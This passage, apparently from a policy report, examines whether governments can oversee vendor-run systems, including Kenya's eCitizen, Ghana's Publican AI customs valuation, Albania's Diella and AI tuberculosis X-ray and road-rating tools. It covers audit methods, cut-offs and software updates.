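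Customs services that use the same supplier's system could set up their own version of port inspections. Each would audit the system on its own shipments, using the same method, and publish the results. If ten services each checked 400 shipments, a service with few valuers could compare its findings with those of nine others. If it found a much lower error rate than its neighbours did, its trade might be simpler, or its auditors might be missing mistakes. To find out which, a neighbour's valuers could price some of its sample again. That would require at least one service in the group to have good valuers, and a government willing to lend them.

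## Government systems run by vendors in Kenya, Ghana and Albania

Even expert valuers cannot audit a system if its supplier keeps the records they need. Kenya, Ghana and Albania each do some government work with software that private companies supplied or helped to build, and judges, auditors or prosecutors have become involved with each system. All three countries have trained auditors and active courts, so a poorer country with the same supplier would probably find oversight harder.

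### Kenya's payments platform

Kenyans pay for passports, driving licences and thousands of other government services through eCitizen, an online portal that private companies built. The portal takes payments and passes them on, and it is not an AI system, so checking it should be much easier than checking a customs valuation.

Yet Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, reported in 2025 that the government did not fully control the platform, because the suppliers still ran it. That would be a problem even if every supplier were honest. If the public paid 100 million shillings in a day and a software fault made the platform record and forward only 97 million, the Treasury's bank balance would still match the platform's report. The Treasury's accountants would find the missing 3 million only if they could see the original payments, for instance in the records of the banks that carried them.

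The government replies that the Treasury can now see whatever eCitizen collects through a new revenue assurance system. The Treasury also wants new regulations and plans to run the platform itself (Githinji, *National Treasury pushes new regulations, plan to run e-Citizen*). A judge, Wendy Micheni, has ordered the government to secure the transaction data, stop anyone altering it and tell banks to keep their records (Kagonye, *Court orders preservation of eCitizen records amid questions over Sh9.4b*). The order came amid questions over 9.4 billion shillings, which may be in transit or in the wrong agency's account rather than stolen.

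Kenya has another reason to want to be able to run eCitizen without its vendors. Odongo's *From fraud to audit obstruction* reports that the World Bank has barred Webmasters Kenya, one of the companies behind eCitizen, and its founder for five years. The ban concerns a small tender in Somalia, so it is not evidence about eCitizen's accounts. But a government that cannot run a platform without its supplier has few options when it learns that the supplier has been barred.

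Kenya has plenty of accountants who can count payments, and it was able to audit eCitizen well enough to find the problem, but it lacked access to the system. It can also regulate the platform, at least through the courts, which in 2025 struck down an order that parents pay school fees through it. Whether Kenya can replace the suppliers will become clear only if the Treasury takes over and payments continue. One platform is not enough to tell whether Kenya lost control because it contracted the work out or because it wrote a poor contract. The case does suggest that a state can fail to oversee a system that its staff are able to understand.

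### How Ghana came to value imports with AI

Ghana's customs service has the kind of system that the hypothetical pump importer would face. The Graphic Online article *Customs valuation, publican AI, future of Ghanaian industry*, by the researcher Daniel Twimasie, lists six ways Ghana valued imports before it bought AI, starting with manual assessment after independence. Private companies inspected goods abroad and later at Ghana's ports. In 2015 customs officers took over valuation, using software from the company West Blue. In 2020 the Integrated Customs Management System (ICUMS) replaced West Blue's system and an older one. ICUMS handles a shipment's paperwork from arrival to any later audit.

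Ghana was able to change suppliers, but West Blue went to court in 2023 over the termination of a contract worth more than 289 million cedis, according to Citinewsroom's *West Blue Ghana sues AG, GRA over termination of GH¢289m contract* (2023).

Ghana's customs officers had been valuing imports themselves for about ten years when the AI was introduced, so Ghana is closer to the state that already has the skill than to the one that never trained anybody. Their work was far from perfect. Customs staff told Twimasie during fieldwork in 2024 that a very high proportion of commercial declarations were inaccurate, and he found that staff relied heavily on a database of reference prices. Large importers could contest a valuation more effectively than small ones.

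Ghana's government turned to AI because revenue was falling short. Finance minister Cassiel Ato Forson told parliament in July 2025 that customs had collected 1.6 billion cedis (12.7 per cent) less than planned in half a year, and that AI would minimise human interference at the ports (MyJoyOnline, 2025). He seems to have regarded customs officers as part of the problem, so he may not think of them as the system's future auditors.

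Ntow (2026), in *Ghana to plug US$127bn revenue leakages with new AI customs tool*, reports that a deputy minister said Ghana imported $127 billion of goods between 2020 and 2025 while importers declared only $52 billion. The $127 billion in the title is the value of all those imports, not lost revenue. Importers would have owed only a fraction of the $75 billion gap in duty. The revenue authority's five-year review put the loss at more than 11 billion cedis, about $1 billion at 2026 exchange rates.

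### How Publican AI values goods

The Ghana Revenue Authority piloted Publican AI in February 2026 and has used it for all import clearance since 12 March. The system analyses invoices, shipping documents, bank transfers and past customs records, then gives officers a value and a list of risks, according to *GRA says Publican AI boosting revenue mobilisation, trade compliance* (Nunoo, 2026).

Officers may not settle on a value below Publican's unless a central office reviews and approves it, according to Tech Labari's *Controversy Brewing at Ghana’s Ports After Integration of a Controversial AI Platform* (2026). In the pump example, an officer who believes the invoice needs the central office's permission to accept $20 a pump, but she can accept the system's $35 on her own authority, so even an officer who knows pumps well has little reason to dispute the system's value.

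Revenue authority officials described the system more modestly to journalists in June, calling it one of several tools and saying it supports officers without replacing them. Both accounts can be true, because an officer still makes the decision but one choice is much easier than the other.

The floor may also break the World Trade Organization's rule that duty normally depends on the price the importer paid. Twimasie points out that the World Customs Organization accepts price databases for spotting risky shipments. The possible breach comes from using the database's price as a minimum.

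Publican does find fraud. The Ghanaian Ministry of Finance's *2026 Mid-year Fiscal Policy Review* (2026) describes a cement manufacturer that declared imported clinker, the main ingredient of cement, at 3 US cents a kilogram. The system flagged the price as too low. Investigators then checked the company's bank payments and the invoice it had given its bank, and found that it had paid 7.5 cents. Another company declared transformers at $8,300 each to customs but at more than $105,000 on the forms it used to send money abroad.

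These cases are encouraging for oversight because the proof came from bank records, which an auditor can compare with declared prices without knowing what clinker is worth. The revenue authority could check a random sample of 400 declarations, including ones that Publican cleared, against payments much faster than officers could price them by hand. The check would not work for every importer. *What the Kontomire seller knows that Publican AI doesn’t* (Bortey, 2026) describes small traders who buy in Dubai, China or Turkey at prices they negotiate face to face. Many of them may leave no bank record, and their prices are also the ones a global database is most likely to get wrong.

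At least one of the ministry's examples needs checking because its published figures do not fit together. An importer of computer equipment declared goods worth more than $3 million in a category with a 10 per cent duty, and customs moved them to the 20 per cent category. According to the ministry, the transaction produced more than 48 million cedis in customs duty. That is about $4.3 million, more than the stated value of the goods. The goods may have been worth far more than $3 million, or the total may include earlier shipments.

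By late August the system had analysed about 366,000 declarations and flagged roughly 24 per cent of them (Nunoo, 2026, *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m*). That is about 88,000 flagged and 278,000 cleared. To judge the system, an auditor would need to know how many of the 88,000 were false alarms and how many of the 278,000 were undervalued. Bortey asked in April how many importers had won on appeal. In August the importers' association was still asking the authority to publish regular performance reports.

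### The undisclosed contract

Ghana's Parliament approved the agreement with the supplier, Truedare Investments, in November 2025. The chairman of its finance committee said the system would collect the revenue due to the state "at no extra cost" (Okine, 2025, *Parliament approves GRA-Truedare deal to digitise customs tracking*). Members received a nine-page request for approval, according to its catalogue entry (Parliament of Ghana, 2025, *Request For Approval Of Publican Digital Inspection Solution Agreement*).

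The Traders Advocacy Group Ghana found in Cyprus's company register that Truedare was registered on 28 December 2024, with share capital of €1,545 and general trade as its listed business, according to B&FT's *TAGG raises concerns over GRA–TRUEDARE digital tracking deal* (2025). The group found no public evidence that Truedare had run a large customs system, but the deputy finance minister said that more than 20 countries had introduced the technology. Both could be right if Truedare sells a product that another company developed. In that case Ghana would need to know which company developed it, and whether that company would keep the system running if the two companies fell out.

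In February 2026 the traders requested the contract under Ghana's Right to Information Act. The revenue authority refused 15 days later, citing a section of the act that protects other companies' commercial information, according to News Ghana's *TAGG Sues Ghana Revenue Authority Over AI Contract Secrecy at Tema Port* (2026). The traders applied to the High Court on 5 March, a week before the system became compulsory. They argued that the contract was of public interest and that the court could order the authority to release at least the parts the act does not exempt. The court heard the matter on 26 March and adjourned it to April so that the authority could file its defence (The Law Platform, 2026).

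Some of the suspicion comes from an earlier arrangement in which Strategic Mobilisation, a Ghanaian company, held contracts with the revenue authority for work that included checking import prices. Ghana's Office of the Special Prosecutor has charged a former finance minister, a former head of the authority and a former head of customs, among others, with conspiring to influence the procurement process to obtain an unfair advantage. The charges are unproven and do not concern Truedare.

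### The strike and the appeals process

Ghana's government says it consulted traders before launching Publican AI. *Publican AI rollout not unilateral* (Atawoge, 2026) reports that a finance ministry official told a radio programme he had shown importers and freight forwarders how the system works. Freight forwarders still stopped paying duties and withdrew their services on 13 April 2026. When the Ghana Shippers' Authority suggested a day later that traders had agreed to suspend the strike, the strikers rejected the claim as misleading, according to The Ghana Report's *Port strike continues as freight forwarders reject suspension claims* (2026).

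Much of the complaint was about appeals. Every dispute went to a secretariat in Accra that sat only twice a week, so an importer whose goods the system flagged on a Monday would wait until Thursday, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). Importers pay storage charges while they wait, and for a small shipment, accepting an inflated value can cost less than contesting it.

The traders suspended the strike after a meeting on 16 April. *Publican AI* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the government restored the earlier appeals process, promised decisions within 24 hours and doubled the appeals committee to 12 members. It refused to suspend the system or to disclose the contract and technical details in full, but trade leaders could question the system and meet its operators. This access is better than nothing, but a demonstration would show the traders very little about errors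 if the operators chose the cases.

The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana objected to the contract in December 2025, but declared in April, after talks with the revenue authority, that it supported the system "unequivocally". In August its support was more conditional. It credited Publican with reducing officers' discretion, which had led to different duties on identical goods. But it also complained that duty assessments for similar shipments still fluctuated and that appeals were slow, four months after the government promised decisions within a day. Freight forwarders were still demanding a suspension in late June.

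### Whether the AI raised the revenue

The ministry's most detailed evidence compares the duties due on the values importers declared with those due on Publican's values. From the pilot to 17 July, the declared values would have produced $1.73 billion and Publican's produced $2.03 billion, a difference of $303 million, or 17.5 per cent. The ministry treats the difference as revenue the state earned because of the system.

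The comparison probably gives Publican too much credit in one respect, because officers did not simply accept declared values before 2026 and would have raised some of these declarations themselves. The right comparison is with what officers would have assessed without the system, which nobody recorded. The comparison could also give the system too little credit, because some importers may have started declaring honestly once they knew about it, and their extra duty would appear as declared revenue. The uplift fell from 26.7 per cent in February to 12.7 per cent in June, then recovered to 16.7 per cent in early July. The fall could reflect greater honesty or importers learning which prices the system accepts. The figures come from the Publican Secretariat, not an independent auditor.

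Total customs revenue should capture all these effects, but the published figures differ. The ministry's review puts monthly revenue at about 4 billion cedis in 2025 and 5.3 to 5.5 billion in 2026, a rise of roughly a third. Anthony Sarpong, the head of the revenue authority, also starts from 4 billion but gives 6.1 billion for July, a rise of about half (MyJoyOnline, 2026). In September he gave the rise in dollars, from about $350 million to more than $450 million (Graphic Online, *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly*, 2026). The allAfrica article reports a rise from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks of the launch.

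Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of customs revenue. If a shortfall of 1.6 billion was 12.7 per cent of the target for the first half of 2025, customs collected about 11 billion in those six months, or 1.8 billion a month, less than half of the ministry's 4 billion. One total may cover only import duties, while the other also includes value added tax and everything else that officers collect at the border. The 2.4 billion may be based on another definition or period.

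The two totals for 2025 still differ. The ministry's four billion a month makes 48 billion, but Joseph Cudjoe, a former member of parliament whose party is now in opposition, gives 56 billion in *President Mahama, GRA and MoF must terminate Truedare Customs deal* (2026). His other figures fit the ministry's total better than his own. He reports an average of 31 billion for 2022 to 2024 and growth of 22.3 per cent a year, and two years of such growth from 31 billion would give about 46 billion in 2025. The revenue authority's 2026 target of 67.54 billion fits either total. It is 21 per cent above 56 billion, close to the trend, and 41 per cent above 48 billion, close to the 40 per cent gain that Sarpong expected from the AI.

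Whether there was any gain depends on which 2025 revenue figure is used. If revenue was 48 billion in 2025, the trend implies 4.9 billion a month in 2026, and the ministry's 5.3 to 5.5 billion is 8 to 12 per cent above that. If it was 56 billion, the trend implies 5.7 billion a month, and collections were 4 to 7 per cent below it. July's 6.1 billion is above the trend in both cases, but it is only one month.

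The trend may also be too high a benchmark for 2026. Ghana's currency lost much of its value between 2022 and 2024, which raised the price of imports in cedis and therefore the duty on them. In 2026 the cedi was rising, according to Ghana's Ministry of Finance, so customs would have collected less on the same goods. However, total government revenue grew by 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the ministry's *2026 Q2 Fiscal Newsletter* (2026). Much of that growth came from taxes on companies and energy that are unrelated to Publican.

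The authority's own estimates are also hard to reconcile. Sarpong says the reforms bring in 1.3 to 1.5 billion cedis more each month. At that rate, Ghana would recover in eight months all the losses the authority's review found over five years. Either the review missed most of the fraud, or something besides the AI raised revenue. Publican probably raised revenue modestly, given the cases it found, but a gain of a third or a half seems unlikely.

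### What a share of the growth would cost

Truedare's pay may depend on these baselines. Cudjoe says he was told that the company receives about 13 per cent of additional revenue. In an earlier GhanaWeb article (2026), he assumed 20 per cent because suppliers in similar deals typically take 10 to 20. The government has not published the share, the baseline or the contract's length, so the calculation below shows what a badly written contract could cost, not what Ghana has agreed to pay.

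Cudjoe starts from revenue of 56 billion cedis and assumes that the system raises it by 45 per cent, or 25.2 billion. A 13 per cent share of that increase would be about 3.3 billion. But the earlier trend of 22.3 per cent would have added 12.5 billion. If Truedare earns its share on the whole increase, about 1.6 billion of its 3.3 billion would come from growth that Ghana could have expected anyway.

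Actual collections have risen by much less than 45 per cent. If they average 5.4 billion cedis a month, or 64.8 billion over the year, the payment would depend almost entirely on what the contract treats as normal revenue.

| Normal revenue for 2026 | Amount | Rise above it | 13 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 total, from the ministry's monthly figure | 48.0 | 16.8 | 2.2 |
| 2025 total, from Cudjoe | 56.0 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
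| Ministry's total plus the 22.3 per cent trend | 58.7 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Cudjoe's total plus the 22.3 per cent trend | 68.5 | None | 0 |

If a government cannot say which of these arrangements its contract uses, it cannot explain to parliament what "no extra cost" means. Money paid to a supplier out of revenue is still public money.

Cudjoe is right to worry that a share gives the company a reason to push values up. But a supplier on a share also loses money on every fraud it misses, while a fixed fee stays the same when the supplier misses an undervalued shipment, and importers will never complain about one. Importers will complain about honest shipments that are overvalued, so the two pressures could keep each other in check, provided that appeals are cheap and quick. At Ghana's ports they were neither when the system started. The safest formula would pay only for corrections that bank records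 confirm and that survive an appeal, because then nobody would have to agree on a baseline.

### Whether Ghana could audit, regulate or replace Publican AI

Ghana probably has the means to audit Publican, including officers who valued imports for a decade, bank records that settle many disputes, and 88,000 flagged declarations to learn from. But the government has kept the contract secret and let the system's own secretariat supply the figures, so it seems unwilling to be checked. The main threat to the officers' skill is the rule about values below Publican's, because it discourages them from working out prices themselves.

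The state can regulate how officials use the system, and the strike forced it to do so within a week. Its power to regulate the supplier depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen. Ghana launched a national AI strategy in April 2026 and has proposed a Responsible AI Authority, but by then every importer was using Publican.

Replacing a vendor's system looks easier in Ghana than in most countries, at least for now. ICUMS still processes the declarations, and Class FM's *GRA/Truedare contract sparks outrage over potential system duplication* reports critics' view that ICUMS already has valuation and risk-profiling functions that customs could switch on or fund properly. If they are right, customs could turn off Publican and keep working. Ghana has also changed customs suppliers before.

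Valuing vehicles is Ghana's best remaining protection against customs officers losing their skills. Vehicles are the largest source of customs revenue, and officers still valued them without Publican when the ministry published its review in July. The ministry plans to add vehicles to the system soon. If it did so at some ports a year before others, in an order set by lottery, it would learn what the AI adds and keep experienced valuers at the remaining ports. Adding vehicles at every port at once would remove that comparison and a large part of the officers' practice.

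Ghana had trained valuers, so its experience is not evidence of what would happen in a country that never trained any. It is also impossible to separate the AI's effects from those of the publicity, the new appeals process and the stronger currency, which all came within the same few months. Reporters covered Publican heavily because organised traders could close a port, and they might not cover a system that misjudged people with less power.

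### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Albania's National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI.

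Diella has much less legal power than its title suggests. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician answers for what it does. Rama said decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk that someone might manipulate the system.

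In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of AKSHI and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concern the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions. If true, they would point to a weakness that no test of the software could reveal. An official can rig a tender before any bid arrives by writing requirements that only one company meets, and friendly companies can submit bids they intend to lose. A system that scored every bid correctly would then choose the arranged winner, much as accurate attendance records in Rajasthan had no effect once officials controlled the exemptions.

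Albania could audit Diella more easily than Ghana can audit Publican, because each tender leaves a file that auditors can review. State auditors could score a random sample of bids without seeing Diella's results, then compare the two. They would also have to examine who wrote the requirements. It is more doubtful that Albania could regulate Diella, because the prime minister, who would have to restrain the system, is also its chief promoter. Replacing it should be technically simple, since other companies sell general-purpose language models and officials have run tenders without AI for decades. But it would be politically harder than cancelling a software contract, because the government would have to admit that a minister had failed.

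Researchers can't tell from Diella's title whether it reduces corruption in Albanian tenders. They would need to know which awards the system influenced and compare them with similar tenders that officials handled alone.

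## Accuracy tests of AI that inspects X-rays and roads

An auditor who doubts one of Albania's tender awards has to judge the bids again, and the bidders may dispute her judgement too. Tuberculosis programmes can check their software more easily. When it flags a chest X-ray as suspicious, a laboratory can test the patient's sputum for the bacteria and show whether the software was right. This check doesn't require anyone who can read an X-ray, which matters a great deal in countries with hardly any radiologists.

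### How a score becomes a referral

The software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100, with higher scores for images that show more signs of tuberculosis. The programme chooses a cut-off and sends people who score above it for a sputum test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacteria's genetic material. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with tuberculosis who score above the cut-off, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who score below. With a lower cut-off, the programme finds more patients but also sends more people without tuberculosis for tests. WHO's targets are a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent and a specificity of at least 70 per cent.

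WHO endorsed the software in 2021 for people aged 15 and over. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how an expert panel compared three products with human readers, without knowing the brands. Accuracy varied from place to place for both software and people, and the ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between them. The panel added that in many clinics the person who reads X-rays has no specific training in radiology, so the software's advantage over these readers may be larger than the studies suggest. According to the World Bank, all low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists, about one per million people, compared with 104 per million in high-income countries.

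The software's value depends on what a programme would do without it. The World Bank describes an Indian government assessment in the state of Maharashtra that found a product called qXR cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. In Nigeria, health camps that already asked people about symptoms found only eight more cases when they added portable X-ray machines with AI, and their costs rose significantly.

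A radiologist might also notice a tumour. The WHO panel had no data on whether the software could tell other lung diseases apart. The World Bank now reports that the software can typically flag a range of them. However, the review *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* concluded that researchers still had to establish how accurately it does so.

### Comparing products on the same X-rays

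An early comparison in Dhaka, Bangladesh, tested five AI products. Morton (2021) reported in *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries* that all five did better than local certified radiologists and halved the number of sputum tests, but that only two met WHO's standards. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that six of its 12 products matched an expert reader, and that some products' accuracy depended on which X-ray equipment took the picture.

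*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays of 774 people from a national survey in South Africa. At cut-offs that caught about 90 per cent of cases, the best product cleared 68 per cent of the people without tuberculosis, and four others cleared more than 60 per cent. The weakest cleared only a third and caught fewer cases than the rest.

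By June 2025, six software products for detecting TB had met WHO's standards after tests by FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostics, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). A health ministry can therefore choose among several similar products, which limits what any one supplier can charge. Few other kinds of government AI offer buyers a choice of independently tested products.

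### One product, different cut-offs

Users still have to set the cut-off after choosing a good product. Three studies tested version 7 of CAD4TB, a Dutch product, against laboratory results: the South African survey, *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), and *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025).

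| Where the X-rays came from | People | Cut-off that catches about 90% of cases | Specificity at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening centres in Dhaka | 12,890 | 50 | 73% |
| South African national survey | 774 | 3 | 56% |
| Screening in South African communities | 1,439 | 5 | 45% |

With the Dhaka cut-off of 50, the software would have caught only 64 per cent of the cases in the South African survey. Everyone in the Dhaka study had symptoms, whereas almost half of the South African sample had none. People without symptoms tend to have earlier disease, which leaves fainter marks on an X-ray. Scars from past tuberculosis also cause errors by both the software and human readers.

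HIV also makes the task harder. In the community study, the software scored a person with tuberculosis higher than a person without it 85 per cent of the time if neither had HIV, but 76 per cent if both did.

Qin and colleagues think the software's true sensitivity and specificity are probably even lower than their estimates. In the South African survey, people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray did not take a sputum test, so nobody knows how many of them were ill.

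### How a programme in Manila set its own cut-off

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran an X-ray truck in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity's staff chose a cut-off without a large research study.

Before staff on the truck used CAD4TB, radiologists there had looked at 641 X-rays and sent 224 people, or 35 per cent, for sputum tests. Staff ran the same X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27, so with a cut-off of 27 they would have sent the same number of people. They set the first cut-off slightly lower, at 25, to catch more cases.

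The laboratory's capacity set the other limit. It could test 30 people a day from a truck that screened up to 87, also about 35 per cent. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5 per cent of people for testing, so staff raised the cut-off score to 28. Eight months later they checked how many people tested positive at each score. Only seven of the 473 people who scored from 28 to 31 had tuberculosis, so the programme raised the cut-off to 32.

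Raising the cut-off from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 known tuberculosis cases. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases. These counts leave out most people with tuberculosis who scored below 28, because the programme tested people with those scores only if they had symptoms or a radiologist objected.

The programme got its starting point from radiologists, and staff valued having one who could overrule the software. The later changes required laboratory results, a spreadsheet and a regular meeting. But a district that never had a radiologist would need another way to find its starting point, for example testing everybody's sputum for a few weeks.

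### What an update does to the cut-off

Suppliers release new versions often and usually keep the brand name. Qin and colleagues ran versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on the Dhaka X-rays. Version 7 was much better at telling sick people from healthy ones, but its scores were 15 points lower on average, and the cut-off that caught 90 per cent of cases fell from 62 to 50. A programme that updated but kept its cut-off at 62 would have caught slightly under 88 per cent of cases, while sending many fewer healthy people for tests. Between versions of qXR, the average score fell by almost eight points, but the cut-off only fell from 61 to 60. The change in average score is therefore not enough to work out how far to move the cut-off.

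In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran an old and a new version of the South Korean product on 2,708 stored X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. At the old cut-off, the new version's sensitivity rose from 90 to 96 per cent, but its specificity fell from 46 to 23 per cent, and the number of sputum tests would have risen by 36 per cent. A new cut-off roughly restored the earlier results. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers have given programmes little guidance on what changes between versions.

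If an update raises scores and gives a laboratory a third more work, the laboratory's staff will ask why. An update that lowers scores is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to complain.

### A loss that looks like a saving

In a hypothetical example, a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The supplier updates the software and everyone's scores fall, but the programme keeps the same cut-off.

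| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 85% |
| People sent for a sputum test | 3,060 | 1,565 |
| Cases found | 90 | 80 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| Tests for each case found | 34 | 20 |

The programme now misses twice as many patients, but its managers see an improvement. They save about $25,000 if each test costs about $17, as in the South African community study, and each test is more likely to find a case. The number of cases found falls from 90 to 80, but chance alone could easily cause a drop that large between one group of 10,000 people and the next.

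The South African study gives a real example of this trade-off, though a higher cut-off caused it, not an update. Scott and colleagues estimated the results of screening 10,000 people with CAD4TB. Raising the cut-off from 5 to the developer's 50 would reduce sputum tests from 5,545 to 1,082, and the cost of finding and treating each case from $3,745 to $2,207. Missed cases, including those the sputum test misses, would rise from 41 to 60. A manager whose target was a low cost per case would choose 50.

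The obvious way to audit the software is to test some of the people it cleared. Before the update, ten of the 6,940 people it cleared had tuberculosis, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 1.4 cases on average. After the update, 20 of 8,435 had the disease, or about 2.4 per 1,000. Roughly four times in ten, the second sample would contain no more cases than the first. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the programme would need to test about 35,000 people each time, which is more than it screens, at a cost of almost $600,000.

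### Cheaper ways to notice

Monitoring the share of people the software refers costs nothing. In this example the share falls from 31 per cent to 16, which a clerk would see within days. But a better version of the software might also refer fewer people, so a fall is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm.

Testing people just below the cut-off reveals more than testing a random sample. If the update lowered everyone's score without changing their order, 1,495 people dropped from just above the cut-off to just below it, and ten of them had tuberculosis, or about 6.7 per 1,000. Before the update, the equivalent group might have included five of the ten missed cases, or 3.3 per 1,000. Telling those rates apart would take about 7,000 tests each time instead of 35,000. That is still a lot for one audit, but a programme could test a few dozen such people every week and add up the results,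 and each test has a better chance of finding a patient. It should also test a few people with very low scores, because some people with tuberculosis score that low.

The best-value test uses a fixed set of X-rays from people whose sputum results are already known. WHO's guidance implies a minimum of 138 confirmed cases for measuring sensitivity when the expected figure is 90 per cent. The old version would flag 124 of those 138 X-rays and the new one 110. Because both versions score the same images, chance differences in who turned up for screening cannot affect the comparison. Suppose 17 of the X-rays fell below the cut-off after the update and three rose above it. If the versions were equally sensitive, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 400 tries. Staff could do the test in a day and then lower the cut-off until the new version flagged 124 again.

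The Manila programme found 633 cases in about a year, so it could build a set by saving images and results. But the software had already flagged most of those patients. A set of only flagged patients would give the old version a perfect score and could never reveal patients whom both versions miss. The set should therefore include people who took a sputum test for some other reason, such as a long cough. It also becomes outdated as the programme buys new X-ray machines or screens different people.

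The supplier must not be able to train its software on the test images. When FIND tested three products for *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, the companies installed their software on computers that FIND controlled, and FIND then blocked their access. A ministry cannot block access this way if its software runs only on the supplier's servers, so its contract should require a copy it can test offline.

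Countries could share a set of X-rays to detect when an update changes the AI's scores, but they would still need local X-rays to choose a new cut-off, as the gap between Dhaka and South Africa shows. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) reports that WHO recommends short local studies with routine patients, and argues that programmes should check again after every substantial update.

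### Roads and bridges

Road agencies have something close to a sputum test in the *International Roughness Index*, which grew out of a World Bank experiment in Brazil in 1982. The index is how much a standard car's suspension would move per kilometre. A survey vehicle with lasers can measure it at normal driving speed, without relying on an engineer's opinion.

Cadamuro, Muhebwa and Taneja (2018), in *Assigning a Grade*, trained a model to rate roads from satellite images, using quality records for 7,000 kilometres of road in Kenya. It rated stretches of road correctly 88 per cent of the time on a two-grade scale and 73 per cent of the time on a five-grade scale. They write that the model needs to improve before anyone can confidently use it on roads it was not trained on.

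An agency most wants to know about roads that are not in the training data, since it already has records for the others. Neighbouring stretches of road usually have the same surface, age and builder. If one stretch is in the training data and another is in the test, the model can score well by recognising the road instead of assessing its condition. A fair local test therefore uses whole roads, or a whole district, left out of the training data.

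A single accuracy figure can also fail to show whether a system finds the roads in poor condition. Suppose 100 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre network are in poor condition. A system that rates every road as good is 90 per cent accurate. A system that finds 60 of the poor kilometres and wrongly marks 60 good ones as poor is also 90 per cent accurate, but only the second system helps plan repairs. Agencies should ask for sensitivity and specificity for road inspection too.

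Photographs taken from a car are cheaper than laser surveys. Arya and colleagues (2021) collected about 26,000 smartphone pictures of roads in Japan, India and the Czech Republic, and found that a model trained only on Japanese roads worked less well in the other two countries. Adding local pictures helped, but someone has to mark the damage in them. Almost anyone can mark a pothole, while it takes training to tell a harmless crack from one that signals a failing foundation.

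Bridges are harder, and there are far fewer tests of AI on them in poorer countries. Even trained inspectors disagree: in a 2001 study for the US Federal Highway Administration, 49 state inspectors rated the same bridges on a scale from 0 to 9, and on average they gave each main part four or five different ratings. Comparing an AI with one inspector would partly measure how unusual that inspector was, so an audit would need several inspectors for each bridge. Photographs also cannot show some damage. The Morandi bridge in Genoa, which collapsed in 2018 and killed 43 people, had steel stays inside concrete that hid their corrosion.

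Somebody also has to keep the reference measurements up to date. In many poorer countries, road agencies depend on donor projects to pay for laser surveys, which may stop when the project ends. An agency that buys AI to save the cost of surveys loses the data it needs to check the AI. Old surveys are a poor substitute because a few rainy seasons can ruin a road that was rated as good. The agency could instead survey a random sample of whole roads each year, covering 5 per cent of its network. For a 7,000-kilometre network, that would be 350 kilometres, or four days' work for a vehicle that covers 100 kilometres a day. The agency could hire the vehicle, as long as the company that sells the AI does not also supply the measurements.

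### Which checks need a specialist

A health ministry needs a statistician more than a radiologist to audit its tuberculosis software. The statistician designs the fixed test set and the sample near the cut-off, and laboratory technicians provide the correct answers. Penda's clinics in Nairobi, by contrast, needed experienced clinicians to judge their AI tool's advice.

Radiologists are needed for what the sputum test cannot settle, such as other lung diseases, poor images, and patients who are ill although their sputum is clear. A few in a national centre could do much of this work for a whole country. They could not read every X-ray if the ministry had to withdraw the software, but a tuberculosis programme could test everybody's sputum instead. In the South African estimates, that cost $4,698 for each case found and treated, about a quarter more than with the software at a cut-off of 5,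 and it missed fewer cases.

A technician with a laser vehicle can check the ratings of roads, but an engineer has to decide why a road is failing and what to do about it. Bridges need engineers at every stage, because their judgement is the main source of ground truth. A bridge agency that has never employed engineers is therefore in much the same position as a customs service that has never had valuers, though the customs service can sometimes use bank records to establish what an importer paid.

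A ministry can hire a statistician this year, but training a new radiologist takes more than ten years. Funding an audit of tuberculosis software may be harder than staffing it, because most of the money goes to sputum tests on people who turn out to be healthy. A finance ministry that looks only at the cost per case will want to cut those tests first.

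## Surveys and counts of who audits government AI

Few governments seem to check their other AI more closely than their tuberculosis software. The evidence comes from surveys of officials and from researchers who counted published audits and recorded failures.

### What governments told the World Bank

The World Bank asked national digital agencies how their governments evaluate the performance of AI investments. Of the 57 that answered the main part of its survey, 12 were in low-income and 12 in lower-middle-income countries. Among those 24 countries, 80 per cent had no means of evaluating AI or only basic ones. Basic evaluation means tracking the rollout and counting how often staff use a system, and a customs service could do both without learning whether any price was right.

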